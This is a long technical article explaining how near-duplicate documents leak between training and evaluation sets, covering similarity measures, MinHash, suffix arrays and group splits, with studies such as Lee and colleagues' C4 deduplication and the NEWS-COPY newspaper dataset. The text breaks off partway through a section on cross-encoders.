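# Near-duplicate removal and leakage control when splitting similar documents into training and evaluation sets

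## Why a random split fails when documents resemble each other

Near-duplicate removal means finding documents in a collection that are almost the same and deleting the surplus copies, or at least keeping them together. Interest in it comes mostly from machine learning, where developers train a model on one part of a collection and test it on another. If the test part contains an edited copy of a training document, the model can get that item right by remembering the original, and the score overstates how well it will do on new documents. Leakage is the general term for information about test items reaching the model in training. Contamination is the case where the training data contains the test items themselves or duplicates of them.

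The model learns from the training set, while developers hold back the test set, or held-out set. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, developers may do anything with the training set, and the test set is used to rank the models. The ranking is useful because the held-out documents stand in for documents nobody has seen yet. However, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, point out that sometimes the whole task is to label a fixed set of documents that is already available, in which case much of what would otherwise count as leakage does no harm.

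The simplest way to pick a test set is to give each document the same chance, say 10%, of landing in it. This works if the documents are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same source and independently of the others. Copies break this assumption, as *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) argues for program files that engineers paste from project to project. *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage model in which groups are drawn independently and each group then produces several samples. Its groups are families of proteins or molecules, but the model also fits a news agency story and its reprints. Because samples are independent only when they come from different groups, the split should assign whole groups at random. Statisticians have long done this when the groups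 are known. For a data set with several rows per customer, for example, the textbook chapter *Resampling* keeps all of a customer's rows on the same side of the split. Documents, however, come with no record of which group they belong to.

The mistake is common. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 publications in total. That count covers all eight types of leakage in the paper's taxonomy, only two of which are duplicates and dependence between training and test samples.

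### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

If a notice on a library door reads "The library closes at 6 pm on Friday for staff training," a second notice with the same words is an exact duplicate. A copy with "5 pm" instead of "6 pm" is a near-duplicate, a document that differs from another only by small edits, noise, abridgement or filled-in template fields. A notice that reads "Our staff have a course this Friday, so please leave by six in the evening" is a semantic duplicate, which has the same content as the original but shares little of its wording.

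Whether the "5 pm" notice should count as a copy depends on the model's task. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had to decide this for 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, a standard benchmark for sorting documents into types such as invoice or letter. They count two copies of one form with different entries as near-duplicates because a page's type depends largely on its layout, which the two copies share, and the entries are irrelevant to the task. The case for treating the two library notices as one item would be weaker if the model had to read the closing time.

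### What the lottery does to copies

Suppose a document exists in m versions, itself included, and the lottery sends each version to the test set with probability t, independently of the rest. One version has landed in the test set. The other m − 1 all join it there with probability t^(m−1), so the chance that at least one of them is in training is

1 − t^(m−1)

If each document is assigned to the test set independently with probability t, a test document with k versions in the corpus has at least one other version in the training set with probability 1 − t^(k−1). At t = 0.1, this probability is 0.90 for a pair, 0.99 for a triple and 0.9999 for five versions. A larger test set lowers it, but even with an even split (t = 0.5), half of the test documents that come from pairs have their near-duplicate in the training set.

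The share of pairs that a random split keeps together is a misleading measure of leakage. If each document has a probability t = 0.1 of going into the test set, then out of 100 pairs of near-duplicates, about 81 go entirely into training, 18 are divided, and one goes entirely into the test set. The split keeps 82 pairs together, but 18 of the 20 test documents have their near-duplicate in training.

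For a whole collection, the expected leaked share of the test set is the average of 1 − t^(m−1) over all documents, counting zero for those without copies. If one document in six belongs to a pair, this share is about 0.9/6, or 15%. It is often higher in real collections. Allamanis computed it for ten collections of program code under a random split with 40% for testing, and got 24.1% for a well-known set of JavaScript files and 77.8% for a set of Java functions. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware photographs, calls this share the leakage rate and defines it as the fraction of test items with a group mate in training. A random split of its images gives 0.75.

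Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the scanned pages in the test set had a counterpart in the training set. The rate was 82% for product specifications and 4% for handwritten pages, as one would expect if templates are the cause. In the validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, the rate was 35.4%. Because the test and validation rates are so close, Larson and Leach conclude that copies are spread throughout the collection, and that the duplicates must be removed because splitting it again cannot help. Their conclusion holds for another random split, but not for a split that keeps copies together.

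### What leakage adds to a score

Let p be the share of test items with a copy in training. The score that the developer sees is a weighted average:

measured score = (1 − p) · (clean score) + p · (score on duplicated items)

If 15% of the evaluation items have near-duplicates in the training set (p = 0.15), a model that answers 60% of the clean items and 90% of the duplicated items correctly scores 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 90 = 64.5% overall. This is 4.5 points above its score on the clean items, and the excess equals p times the 30-point gap between the two scores.

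Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, assigns commodity codes to short purchase descriptions from California state agencies, which buy the same things repeatedly. Under a random split, 58.2% of the test rows had text that also appeared in the training set. A simple word-based classifier got 56.0% of these rows right and 31.9% of the rest. Its overall accuracy, the figure a paper would normally report, was 45.9%. Gupta also gives a rough comparison from a commercial product that looks up known items first and sends only unfamiliar ones to a model. Human reviewers accepted 32.4% of that model's suggestions unchanged, which is close to the 31.9% on unseen text and far from 45.9%. This is weak evidence, because Gupta founded the company behind the product, the product uses different codes, and the figure pools one month of data from three customers.

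The clean score in the formula differs from the score obtained by splitting the collection again without leakage. When Gupta kept all rows with the same text on the same side of the split, the classifier scored 40.8%, well above the clean score of 31.9%. Gupta attributes the difference to more varied training rows and to near-duplicates and shared brand names, which still help the model because the grouping catches only identical text. The type of purchase probably matters too. Under a random split, the rows without a match in training are mostly one-off purchases, which may be odd items and hard to code, whereas the regrouped test set includes a proportionate share of common purchases.

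One objection to the formula is that duplicated items may just be easier, so a model would do better on them even without a copy in training. Larson and Leach tested this by removing the test pages that had a counterpart in training. Models trained on the collection lost 1.8 to 4.2 points. Of the models that had never trained on it, six, most of which read the page image, changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so the remaining pages were no harder for them. The control is less clean than Larson and Leach make it sound, because two of the four large language models working from the pages' text lost more than two points. Still, most of the drop in the trained models looks like memorization.

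No fixed adjustment can correct a score inflated by leakage, because leakage helps some models more than others. On Gupta's other collection, purchases by Washington State agencies, a method that copies the code of the most similar training item scored 87.5% under a random split, and a neural network scored 87.1%. When identical texts were kept together, they scored 79.5% and 83.0%, so the network's advantage appeared only in the second split. Allamanis found that larger networks gained more from copies than smaller ones, and that the gain was largest on rare items such as the names programmers give to variables and functions. Removing copies from the test set lowered accuracy in predicting those names from 17.7% to 8.6%, while accuracy over all parts of the code fell only from 55.1% to 49.1%.

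Duplicates sometimes belong in the test set because they also occur in real use. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that restores readable names in scrambled code. Users give it bundles full of libraries that were in its training data, so a test without any such library would understate how useful the tool is. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence.

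### Measuring resemblance

To keep copies together one has to find them, and that takes a number for how alike two documents are. The oldest measure counts shared wording. Cut each document into overlapping sequences of a few words, and let A and B be the two sets of sequences. Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of sequences the two documents share, divided by the number found in either. The "6 pm" and "5 pm" notices have nine three-word sequences each. They share six, and twelve different ones occur in total, so J = 0.5. With single words in place of sequences the figure is 10/12, or 0.83. Length matters as well: the same one-word change in the middle of a 500-word document leaves J at about 0.99. Very short documents therefore need separate care, and Allamanis left out files with fewer than 20 names in them.

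A related measure, containment, is the share of one document's sequences that also occur in another document or set. If a 100-sequence notice appears whole inside an article with 1,000 sequences, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, but the notice's containment in the article is 1.

Neither measure can see a semantic duplicate. The notice about the staff course shares no three-word sequence with the original, so both come out at zero. The same goes for a pair of advertisements for sports shoes that Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM × DATA*, use as their example, with one pitch in two wordings. For such cases people turn to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and training has shaped the network so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the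 angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, and 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Real embeddings have many more entries, and the ones that Larson and Leach used have 512 per page.

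### From similar pairs to a split

The usual procedure follows a fixed order: represent the documents, search for similar pairs, apply a threshold, link the pairs that pass, group the linked documents, assign each whole group to either training or evaluation, and audit the result.

Each document is first represented as a set of word sequences or an embedding. Searching for matches then takes the most computation, because n documents make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million documents. The common shortcut for word overlap is MinHash, which reduces each document to a short signature used to estimate Jaccard similarity. For embeddings, it is a nearest-neighbour index, a data structure that finds the most similar embeddings quickly, though most versions miss some. The share of true matches that a search finds is its recall.

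The threshold is the similarity at or above which two documents count as duplicates. Lowering it catches more real copies but also matches more unrelated documents. Larson and Leach used cosine similarity only to pick ten candidates from the training set for each test page. They then required a minimum amount of matching text and a minimum number of matching points in the two images. They tuned both minimums on 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand and chose a setting that made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones, so their 35.2% is a lower bound.

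In a similarity graph, each document is a point, and a link joins every pair whose similarity is at or above the threshold. A connected component is a set of documents joined by chains of links, with no link to any document outside the set. For example, if the threshold is 0.85, A and B have similarity 0.9, B and C also have 0.9, and A and C have only 0.7, then A and C don't count as duplicates, but all three documents belong to one component. They must stay on the same side of the split, because if A were in training and C in the test set, B would match a document on the other side wherever it was placed. Union-find is an algorithm that builds these components by merging documents one link at a time.

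Chains of links can also join most of a dataset into one component. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) evaluates software that translates database code, using 1,833 pairs of source and target code. Grouping these pairs by shared target and by the part of the documentation they came from put 96% of them into a single component, which left almost nothing to split. Grouping by target alone gave 664 components, the largest with 51 pairs. To guard against links that arise by chance, Lavertu and colleagues look for clusters with more internal links than chance would produce, instead of using plain components.

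A group split assigns each group of linked documents whole to training or to test. In the database study, the groups were assigned in random order, each to whichever of the three portions was furthest below its quota of 60, 20 or 20%. The portions were almost exactly as large as before, and the share of test items whose target also appeared in training fell from 72% to zero. However, the number of different targets in the test set also fell, from 236 to 118, because all the repetitions in a group now go into the same portion.

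The last step is to audit the split. The database study added an automatic check for shared targets, which failed on every pair of portions in the old split and passed on the new one. But 88 of the 113 documentation families in the new test set still have members in training, because nobody had grouped by family. A group split guarantees separation only for documents linked in the graph, a limit that *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) states for its own collection of songs. It therefore makes sense to audit with a different measure from the one used to build the graph. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish texts, does this by checking containment after deduplicating by Jaccard similarity.

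### Thinning, separating and decontaminating

People use these tools for three jobs, which differ in what one may throw away.

Thinning a training set means removing repetition to save computing time and to keep the model from giving too much weight to repeated material. Any copy can be removed as long as one document from each group stays. Allamanis suggests an alternative to deletion, which is to give each of c copies a weight of 1/c, so that the group counts as one document and the small variations remain available. In most of his experiments, models did better on new code after thinning, but a tool for naming variables dropped from 34.4% to 29.4%, perhaps because it had less training data. Removing semantic duplicates is riskier, because two different wordings of one fact may both be useful.

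Thinning the training set does not protect the test. It leaves one copy of everything, and one is enough to leak.

Separating training and test data does not require deleting documents. *Data leakage in cross-modal retrieval training* (2023), which repaired a collection of sound recordings, puts duplicates in the same split rather than deleting them, because deletion would shrink the dataset. If deletion is easier, deleting from only one of the two sets is enough. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, drops test pages that are too similar to any training page, because criminals build many sites from one kit and seldom leave a record of which sites share a kit. However, deleting from the test set changes what the test measures. When Larson and Leach did this, the test set shrank from 40,000 pages to 25,923 and lost more than four fifths of its product specifications. Deleting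 from the training set leaves the test set unchanged but reduces the training data. Duplicates within the test set are not leakage, but they make its error bars too narrow.

Decontamination means removing known benchmark items from training data. Changing a benchmark that someone else has published would make its scores no longer comparable, so developers can only remove training documents, and they must remove every match. A deduplication tool that keeps one document per group would leave a copy of each leaked benchmark question in the training data. Deciding what counts as a match is the hard part. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched an open language model's training data for puzzles similar to those in ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The pairs with high cosine similarity included many exact duplicates and a few semantic ones, but most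 of the others were much easier puzzles of the same general type. Deleting everything above the similarity threshold would have removed a good deal of legitimate practice material along with the leaked questions.

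## C4 and RealNews: copies shared by training and validation sets

Developers train language models largely on web text, which contains many copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) built tools that could search hundreds of millions of documents for copies, and used them to measure the overlap between commonly used training and validation sets. They examined four English collections: C4, with about 360 million web pages, used to train the model T5; RealNews, with 31 million news articles; LM1B, with 30 million single sentences from news commentary; and the English part of Wiki-40B, with 2.9 million Wikipedia pages.

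### Finding candidate pairs with MinHash

C4 contains about 65 quadrillion pairs of pages, far too many to compare one by one. MinHash signatures get around this.

Lee and colleagues split each document at the spaces and collected all its five-word sequences. A hash function turns each sequence into an effectively random number that is always the same for the same sequence. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document. A second hash function orders the sequences differently and so yields another smallest number. With 9,000 functions, each document has a signature of 9,000 smallest numbers.

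The signature works because the probability that any one of these values matches between two documents equals their Jaccard similarity. If the sequences of both documents are pooled and put in random order, each sequence is equally likely to come first. If the first one occurs in both documents, they have the same smallest value; otherwise, their values differ. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared sequences divided by the number found in either document. The "6 pm" and "5 pm" library notices share six of their twelve three-word sequences, so about half of the values in their signatures would match.

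Comparing every pair of signatures would still take 65 quadrillion steps, so the program splits each signature into r = 450 bands of b = 20 values. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 values match in at least one band. To find these pairs, the program combines each document's 20 values into a single value for each band, then groups the documents that share it.

If the Jaccard similarity is s, all 20 values in a band agree with probability s^20. The band fails with probability 1 − s^20, and all 450 bands fail with probability (1 − s^20)^450. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore

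1 − (1 − s^b)^r = 1 − (1 − s^20)^450

At s = 0.7, s^20 is about 0.0008. The chance that all 450 bands fail is 0.9992^450, or about 0.70, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.30. At s = 0.8, s^20 is about 0.0115. The chance that all 450 bands fail is then 0.005, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.995.

| Jaccard similarity | One band agrees | Pair becomes a candidate |
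|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 12% | almost 100% |

The curve is steep around 0.72, where the chance is one half. Adding values to each band moves the steep part to the right, and adding bands moves it to the left. Lee and colleagues also tried 40 bands of 20 values, which suits a threshold of 0.9 and needs only 800 hash functions. This setting finds 99.4% of pairs at 0.9, but only 37% at 0.8. They preferred the setting with more hash functions because a later check can remove false candidates, but no later step can recover missed pairs. However, they report no hand-labelled pairs for counting the misses. The newspaper collection NEWS-COPY later supplied such pairs.

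### Checking the candidates and grouping them

For each candidate pair, Lee and colleagues computed the actual Jaccard similarity and dropped the pair unless it was above 0.8. For the remaining pairs they computed the edit similarity:

EditSim(x, y) = 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Here |x| is the length of x in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns x into y. A pair counted as near-duplicates if its edit similarity was also above 0.8. This second check is useful because a set of word sequences does not record their order. A page with its paragraphs reordered keeps nearly all its five-word sequences, but its edit similarity to the original can be low. The check is slow on long documents, so it comes last.

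The Jaccard check is much stricter than the edit check when edits are scattered through a text. The two library notices differ in one word out of 11, so their edit similarity is 0.91. But that word belongs to five of the seven five-word sequences in each notice, so J is only 2/12, or 0.17, and the pair would practically never become a candidate. With one changed word in the middle of a document, J stays at 0.8 or more only if the document has at least 49 words. Longer documents also fall below 0.8 if the changes are frequent. If someone replaces ten words at random in a 100-word text, about 58% of the sequences stay the same, and J falls to about 0.41 while the edit similarity is still 0.9. Scanning errors have the same effect, so word overlap works poorly on badly scanned text.

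The method works better on templates because their changes are concentrated in a few fields. For example, two pages with an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8 advertise parking near different restaurants, with the same sales pitch around the restaurant's name. Whether these are copies depends on the task, as with the library notices, but a model that has seen one can predict most of the other.

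Lee and colleagues then linked all matching documents in a graph and took its connected components as clusters. In C4, most clusters (1.8 million) were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933.

### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

Two documents can also have a low Jaccard similarity but share one long passage. To find such passages, Lee and colleagues joined the whole collection into one string and built a suffix array, which lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated string "ana" begins two neighbouring entries, "ana" and "anana". Any passage that occurs twice in the collection likewise produces neighbours with a long common beginning, so one pass down the list finds all the repeats.

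Lee et al. (2022) set the minimum length of a repeated passage at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. The researchers read through matches of 25 tokens and found no false ones, then doubled that length to be safe. Their program deletes the repeated passage and leaves the rest of the document. One such passage in C4 is a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations, which occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set.

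The suffix array marked 7.18% of the tokens in C4's training set as repeats, and 19.4% in RealNews. It found few repeats in LM1B, where 90% of the sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, the minimum length for a match. In C4, the suffix array also found a repeated 50-token passage in 77% of the pages that the MinHash procedure removed. The other 23% differ from their near-duplicates too often to share 50 tokens in a row.

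Developers still use both methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open language model, describes exact matching of whole documents, then MinHash with a Jaccard check, then suffix arrays. It also describes a rule for removing the short pieces of text left between deleted passages.

### Copies that earlier cleaning had missed

The MinHash procedure found near-duplicates across the split in all four collections.

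| Collection | Validation items with a near-duplicate in training | Training items with a near-duplicate in validation |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.59% |
| RealNews | 14.35% | 1.25% |
| LM1B | 4.92% | 0.07% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.72% | 0.26% |

C4 and RealNews had copies shared by their training and validation sets even though their makers had already removed duplicates. For C4, the makers hashed every paragraph and deleted any whose hash had occurred before, which misses paragraphs that differ by even one word. For example, two C4 pages advertise Condor holiday flights in the same words, except that one is about Halifax to Basel and the other about Maui to Dubrovnik. For RealNews, the makers hashed only the first 100 characters of each article. They missed a duplicate Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia because one website had put a photo caption in front of it.

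The size of the overlap depends on how a match is defined. Lee and colleagues mention that the developers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, found a 13.2% overlap between LM1B's test and training sets. They looked for shared eight-word sequences, a much looser criterion than the similarity of whole sentences.

### Keeping the test copy

When a text appeared in both the training data and the validation or test set, Lee and colleagues deleted the training copy and kept the other. A deduplication program that keeps the first copy it finds would often delete the validation copy instead. The validation set would then lose many templated pages and agency stories, and scores on it would no longer be comparable with published ones.

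Their rule removes the shared pages from the training set, which can better tolerate the loss. In C4, these make up 1.59% of the training pages, or about 5.8 million. That is hundreds of times the number of validation pages with a match in training, because one templated validation page can match thousands of training pages.

The rule has a drawback for large clusters. Judging by the wedding sentence, C4's validation set is about a thousandth the size of its training set. If the split was random, a cluster of 250,933 pages would have about 250 members in validation, and the rule would remove the whole cluster from training. The model would be tested on a kind of page it had never been trained on, although it is one of the most common kinds on the web. A developer who expects the model to process such pages in use may find this test too harsh.

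### The effect on scores

Developers usually score a language model on held-out text by its perplexity. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Lower is better. A model that always wavers between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10.

Lee and colleagues took Transformer-XL, a published model trained on LM1B, and split the LM1B validation set into sentences with and without a near-duplicate in the training set. The model's perplexity was 10.11 on the duplicated sentences and 23.58 on the unique ones. Over the whole validation set it was 21.77, about 8% lower than on the unique sentences. For Grover, a model trained on RealNews, the gap was smaller but grew with model size. A small version's perplexity was 12% lower on duplicated articles than on unique ones (13.77 against 15.73), and a larger version's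 was 19% lower (7.68 against 9.45).

These gaps don't prove memorization, because sentences that people copy a lot may simply be easier to predict. As a better test, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each for about two passes over its data: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicates, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. All three had similar perplexity on unique validation pages. On validation pages with a near-duplicate in the original training set, the two models trained on cleaned data did clearly worse than the first. All three models were tested on the same pages, so the first model's advantage must have come from the copies.

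The three models also differed in how much training text they copied. Lee and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with each model and counted a token as memorized if it was part of a 50-token string that occurs word for word in the training data. Some runs used no prompt, and others used the first 32 tokens of a real page. The table gives the share of memorized tokens after one pass over the data.

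| Start of the text | Original C4 | Without near-duplicates | Without repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Training page with copies | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Validation page with a copy in training | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Validation page without one | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

The third row shows the effect of leakage. Given the opening of a validation page, the model trained on the original C4 recited training text 65 times as often if the page had a copy in the training set. Deduplicating the training data cut the rate for pages with copies by at least nine tenths. In the model trained without near-duplicates, that rate was still higher than the rate for unique pages, so some resemblance between the training and validation pages must have remained. Each dataset had only one large model, so small differences in the table mean little, but drops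 of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

Removing duplicates did not make the models worse on other text. Removing repeated passages lowered the large model's perplexity on Wiki-40B by almost three points, while repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about one point. Removing still more text might not keep helping, and later experiments with the FineWeb collection tested this.

### Why altered copies leak

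Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy of a text contributes to memorization compared with an exact one. Small changes might protect the test, since a model can only recite a copy word for word if the copy is exact.

Researchers had a language model write 200 sequences of 100 tokens each. For each sequence, they tossed a coin to decide whether to insert it in the training data, a set of 100 public-domain books with 8.8 million tokens. They put the original and nine altered copies of each chosen sequence into a single book. They then trained four existing models (GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) on the books for one pass.

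An early version of *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) measured memorization with a membership inference attack, which uses the probabilities a model gives a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. The attack's score is the chance that it ranks a sequence hidden in the training data above one that was left out, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten exact copies. It was still 0.87 for ten copies when four tokens in 100 changed from copy to copy.

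In the 2026 experiments, Shilov and colleagues converted such figures into an exchange rate between altered and exact copies. They repeated the training with one to ten exact copies and found how many gave the same success as the altered ones. A rate of 1 means that an altered copy has as much effect as an exact one, and 0 means that it has no effect.

With 10 of its 100 tokens replaced, a copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact one, depending on the model. With half of the tokens replaced, it was worth 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting tokens lowered a copy's value less than replacing them. For GPT-Neo, a training copy with one random token inserted after every 20 tokens was worth 0.83 of an exact one, and a copy with ten random tokens in each gap was worth 0.70.

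Meaning had only a small effect on memorization. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave 0.65 in GPT-Neo, and replacing them with random ones gave 0.54. Paraphrases by three language models gave only 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34, with higher values for those that shared more wording with the original. Even the highest of these was below the 0.43 for a copy containing 15 random tokens, which is partly nonsense. Shared wording is therefore roughly the right thing to measure for this kind of memorization. Semantic duplicates may still help a model in other ways, such as by teaching it how to solve the problem.

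The usual similarity thresholds miss many near-duplicates because they require too much shared wording. A text with ten words in 100 replaced at random has a Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.41 on five-word sequences, so the procedure of Lee and colleagues would not remove it, though it may have more than half the effect of an exact copy. Shilov and colleagues found many such texts in SlimPajama, even though its builders had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, discarding half of the data. They examined 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times word for word. On average, each had another 4,000 versions within 14 edits and more than 24,000 within 50. Deleting repeated 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 versions per sequence within 20 edits. Shilov and colleagues chose these sequences for their many repeats, so they are not typical,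 but over 700,000 sequences in the collection occur at least 1,000 times.

The original was always among the ten versions, so the experiments measure how much altered copies strengthen the model's memory of a text it has also seen in its exact form. This limits what they can show about leakage, because after a deduplicated split the model has seen only the altered copies. The attack may also succeed on a text even when the model can't answer a question about it, so its success doesn't measure test performance.

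### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect on test scores directly, using exact copies. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems whose test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions (about 1.4 million tokens). They trained small models, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of this test set. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text. The models then wrote full solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

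With up to 10 copies of the test in the training data, models scored close to those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. The increase did not reflect mathematical skill, because all the models' scores fell to about zero when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Pure recall would explain the drop with changed numbers, since the memorized answer is then wrong. However, models this small cannot solve competition problems anyway, so the experiment cannot show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from leaked solutions.

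By another measure, even one copy made a difference. Schaeffer and colleagues used the losses of models of different sizes to estimate the lowest test loss (the logarithm of perplexity) that training on clean data could reach with unlimited compute. The estimate was 3.594, a perplexity of about 36. Almost all the models whose training data included one copy had a lower loss than this. With 316 copies, the estimated limit fell to 0.035, a perplexity of 1.04, which means near-certainty about every token.

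The two results are consistent because reciting a solution takes a long run of correct tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 has a perplexity of only 1.01. But if it picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, it reproduces a 100-token solution without an error 37% of the time, and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. The scores above come from models that always chose the most likely token. When Schaeffer and colleagues let the models pick at random, scores fell by a factor of about 2 at low contamination and up to 40 at high contamination. A developer who suspects leakage could use this drop as a test, although it has only been tried on these small models.

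The effect of copies depends on their share of the training data as well as their number, so the threshold of 100 copies should not be treated as a general rule. The models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up 2% of the data for the largest model and about 21% for the smallest. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for longer on fresh web text, test loss rose for contaminated models and fell for clean ones.

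*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found the same dilution in larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Test items from several benchmarks were inserted up to 256 times, and the models memorized them better when the training set had 100 billion tokens than when it had 500 billion. On some benchmarks, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted items, with little gain on others. Many of these benchmarks only require the model to prefer the right answer to a few wrong ones, which takes much less memorization than writing out a solution.

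*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that the effect also faded as training continued. It inserted benchmark questions 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and more repetitions gave a larger effect. After much more training, the effect was still detectable for the questions inserted 144 times. Oddly, it was also detectable for those inserted 4 times but not for those inserted 12 or 36 times, probably because the groups of questions differed in difficulty to begin with.

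The models in all these experiments were trained on most of their data only once. Developers often train a classifier for many passes over a small collection, so it probably gets much more exposure to one near-duplicate than a model trained on a web corpus does. This may be why single copies of forms and purchase descriptions raised scores so much.

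## NEWS-COPY: embeddings tested against hand-labelled duplicates

A developer can check the pairs a duplicate detector reports to find out how many are false matches. Counting the duplicates it misses is much harder, because they could be anywhere in the collection. Labelling random pairs does not help, since duplicates are so rare that almost every pair drawn would be unrelated.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* by using old newspapers. Stories from syndicates and from news agencies such as the Associated Press once made up over half the content of local US newspapers. Editors often shortened them to fit the page. Because news goes stale quickly, copies of a story appeared within a few days of each other, so annotators only have to search those days.

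### Labelling whole days of front pages

The researchers chose four days at random (two consecutive days in 1930, one in 1955 and one in 1974) and collected every front-page article from their newspapers. Software cut the scanned pages into articles and turned the images into text. Student assistants started with rough clusters that linked any two articles with at least 1% overlap in five-word sequences. They removed incorrect links, merged clusters that belonged together, and checked every article still outside a cluster. Without this last step, the labels would have contained only duplicates that word overlap can find. Two annotators agreed on 98.1% of the pairs they both labelled.

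The NEWS-COPY collection has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs, including extra training material from 1920 to 1977. The 1955 day is for choosing settings, and the other three days are the test set. Their 14,211 articles make 101 million pairs, of which about one in 1,800 is a duplicate.

Two articles count as duplicates if they come from the same original article, however badly scanned or shortened. An updated version of a story does not count as a duplicate, and neither do two agencies' reports of the same event, even if they contain the same quotation. This definition suits a historian who wants to know how widely a story was reprinted. It is a little narrow for splitting data, because an update may repeat most of the earlier text and so leak it across the split.

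### Training a bi-encoder on pairs

A bi-encoder is a neural network that converts each text separately into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that two texts can be compared by comparing their embeddings. Silcock and colleagues started from a version of S-BERT that had been trained on over a billion sentence pairs to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. The model processes the first 512 tokens of an article and averages the results into one embedding.

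They trained this model further on 36,291 duplicate pairs and 37,637 non-duplicate pairs. About two thirds of the non-duplicates were hard negatives, meaning pairs that look alike but have different sources. *Newswire* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of such pairs, articles by different agencies about the same event and successive updates to a developing story. The remaining non-duplicates were random pairs, which are less useful because almost any model can tell unrelated articles apart.

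The training method is contrastive learning. Let d be the cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Each pair adds a penalty to the total that training tries to reduce:

duplicates: d²

non-duplicates: max(0, m − d)²

The penalty for a duplicate pair increases with the distance between its two documents. A non-duplicate pair incurs a penalty only if its distance is less than the margin m, which was 0.2 here, so the penalty is zero once cosine similarity is below 0.8.

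Silcock and colleagues used a variant that counts only the difficult pairs in each batch. According to the Sentence Transformers documentation page *Quora Duplicate Questions*, these are the non-duplicate pairs that are closer together than the farthest duplicate pair, and the duplicate pairs that are farther apart than the closest non-duplicate pair. Suppose a batch has two duplicate pairs, at distances 0.02 and 0.10, and two non-duplicate pairs, at 0.06 and 0.30. The non-duplicate pair at 0.06 is closer together than the duplicate pair at 0.10, so no threshold can classify all four correctly. Only these two pairs count, and their penalty is 0.10² + (0.2 − 0.06)² = 0.0296.

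### Rereading the closest pairs

A bi-encoder compresses each article separately from the one it will be compared with. A cross-encoder takes both articles as a single input, so it can use details such as a different number of victims in two reports of a fire. However, it needs a separate run for every pair, which would mean 101 million runs for the test set, compared with 14,211 for the bi-encoder.

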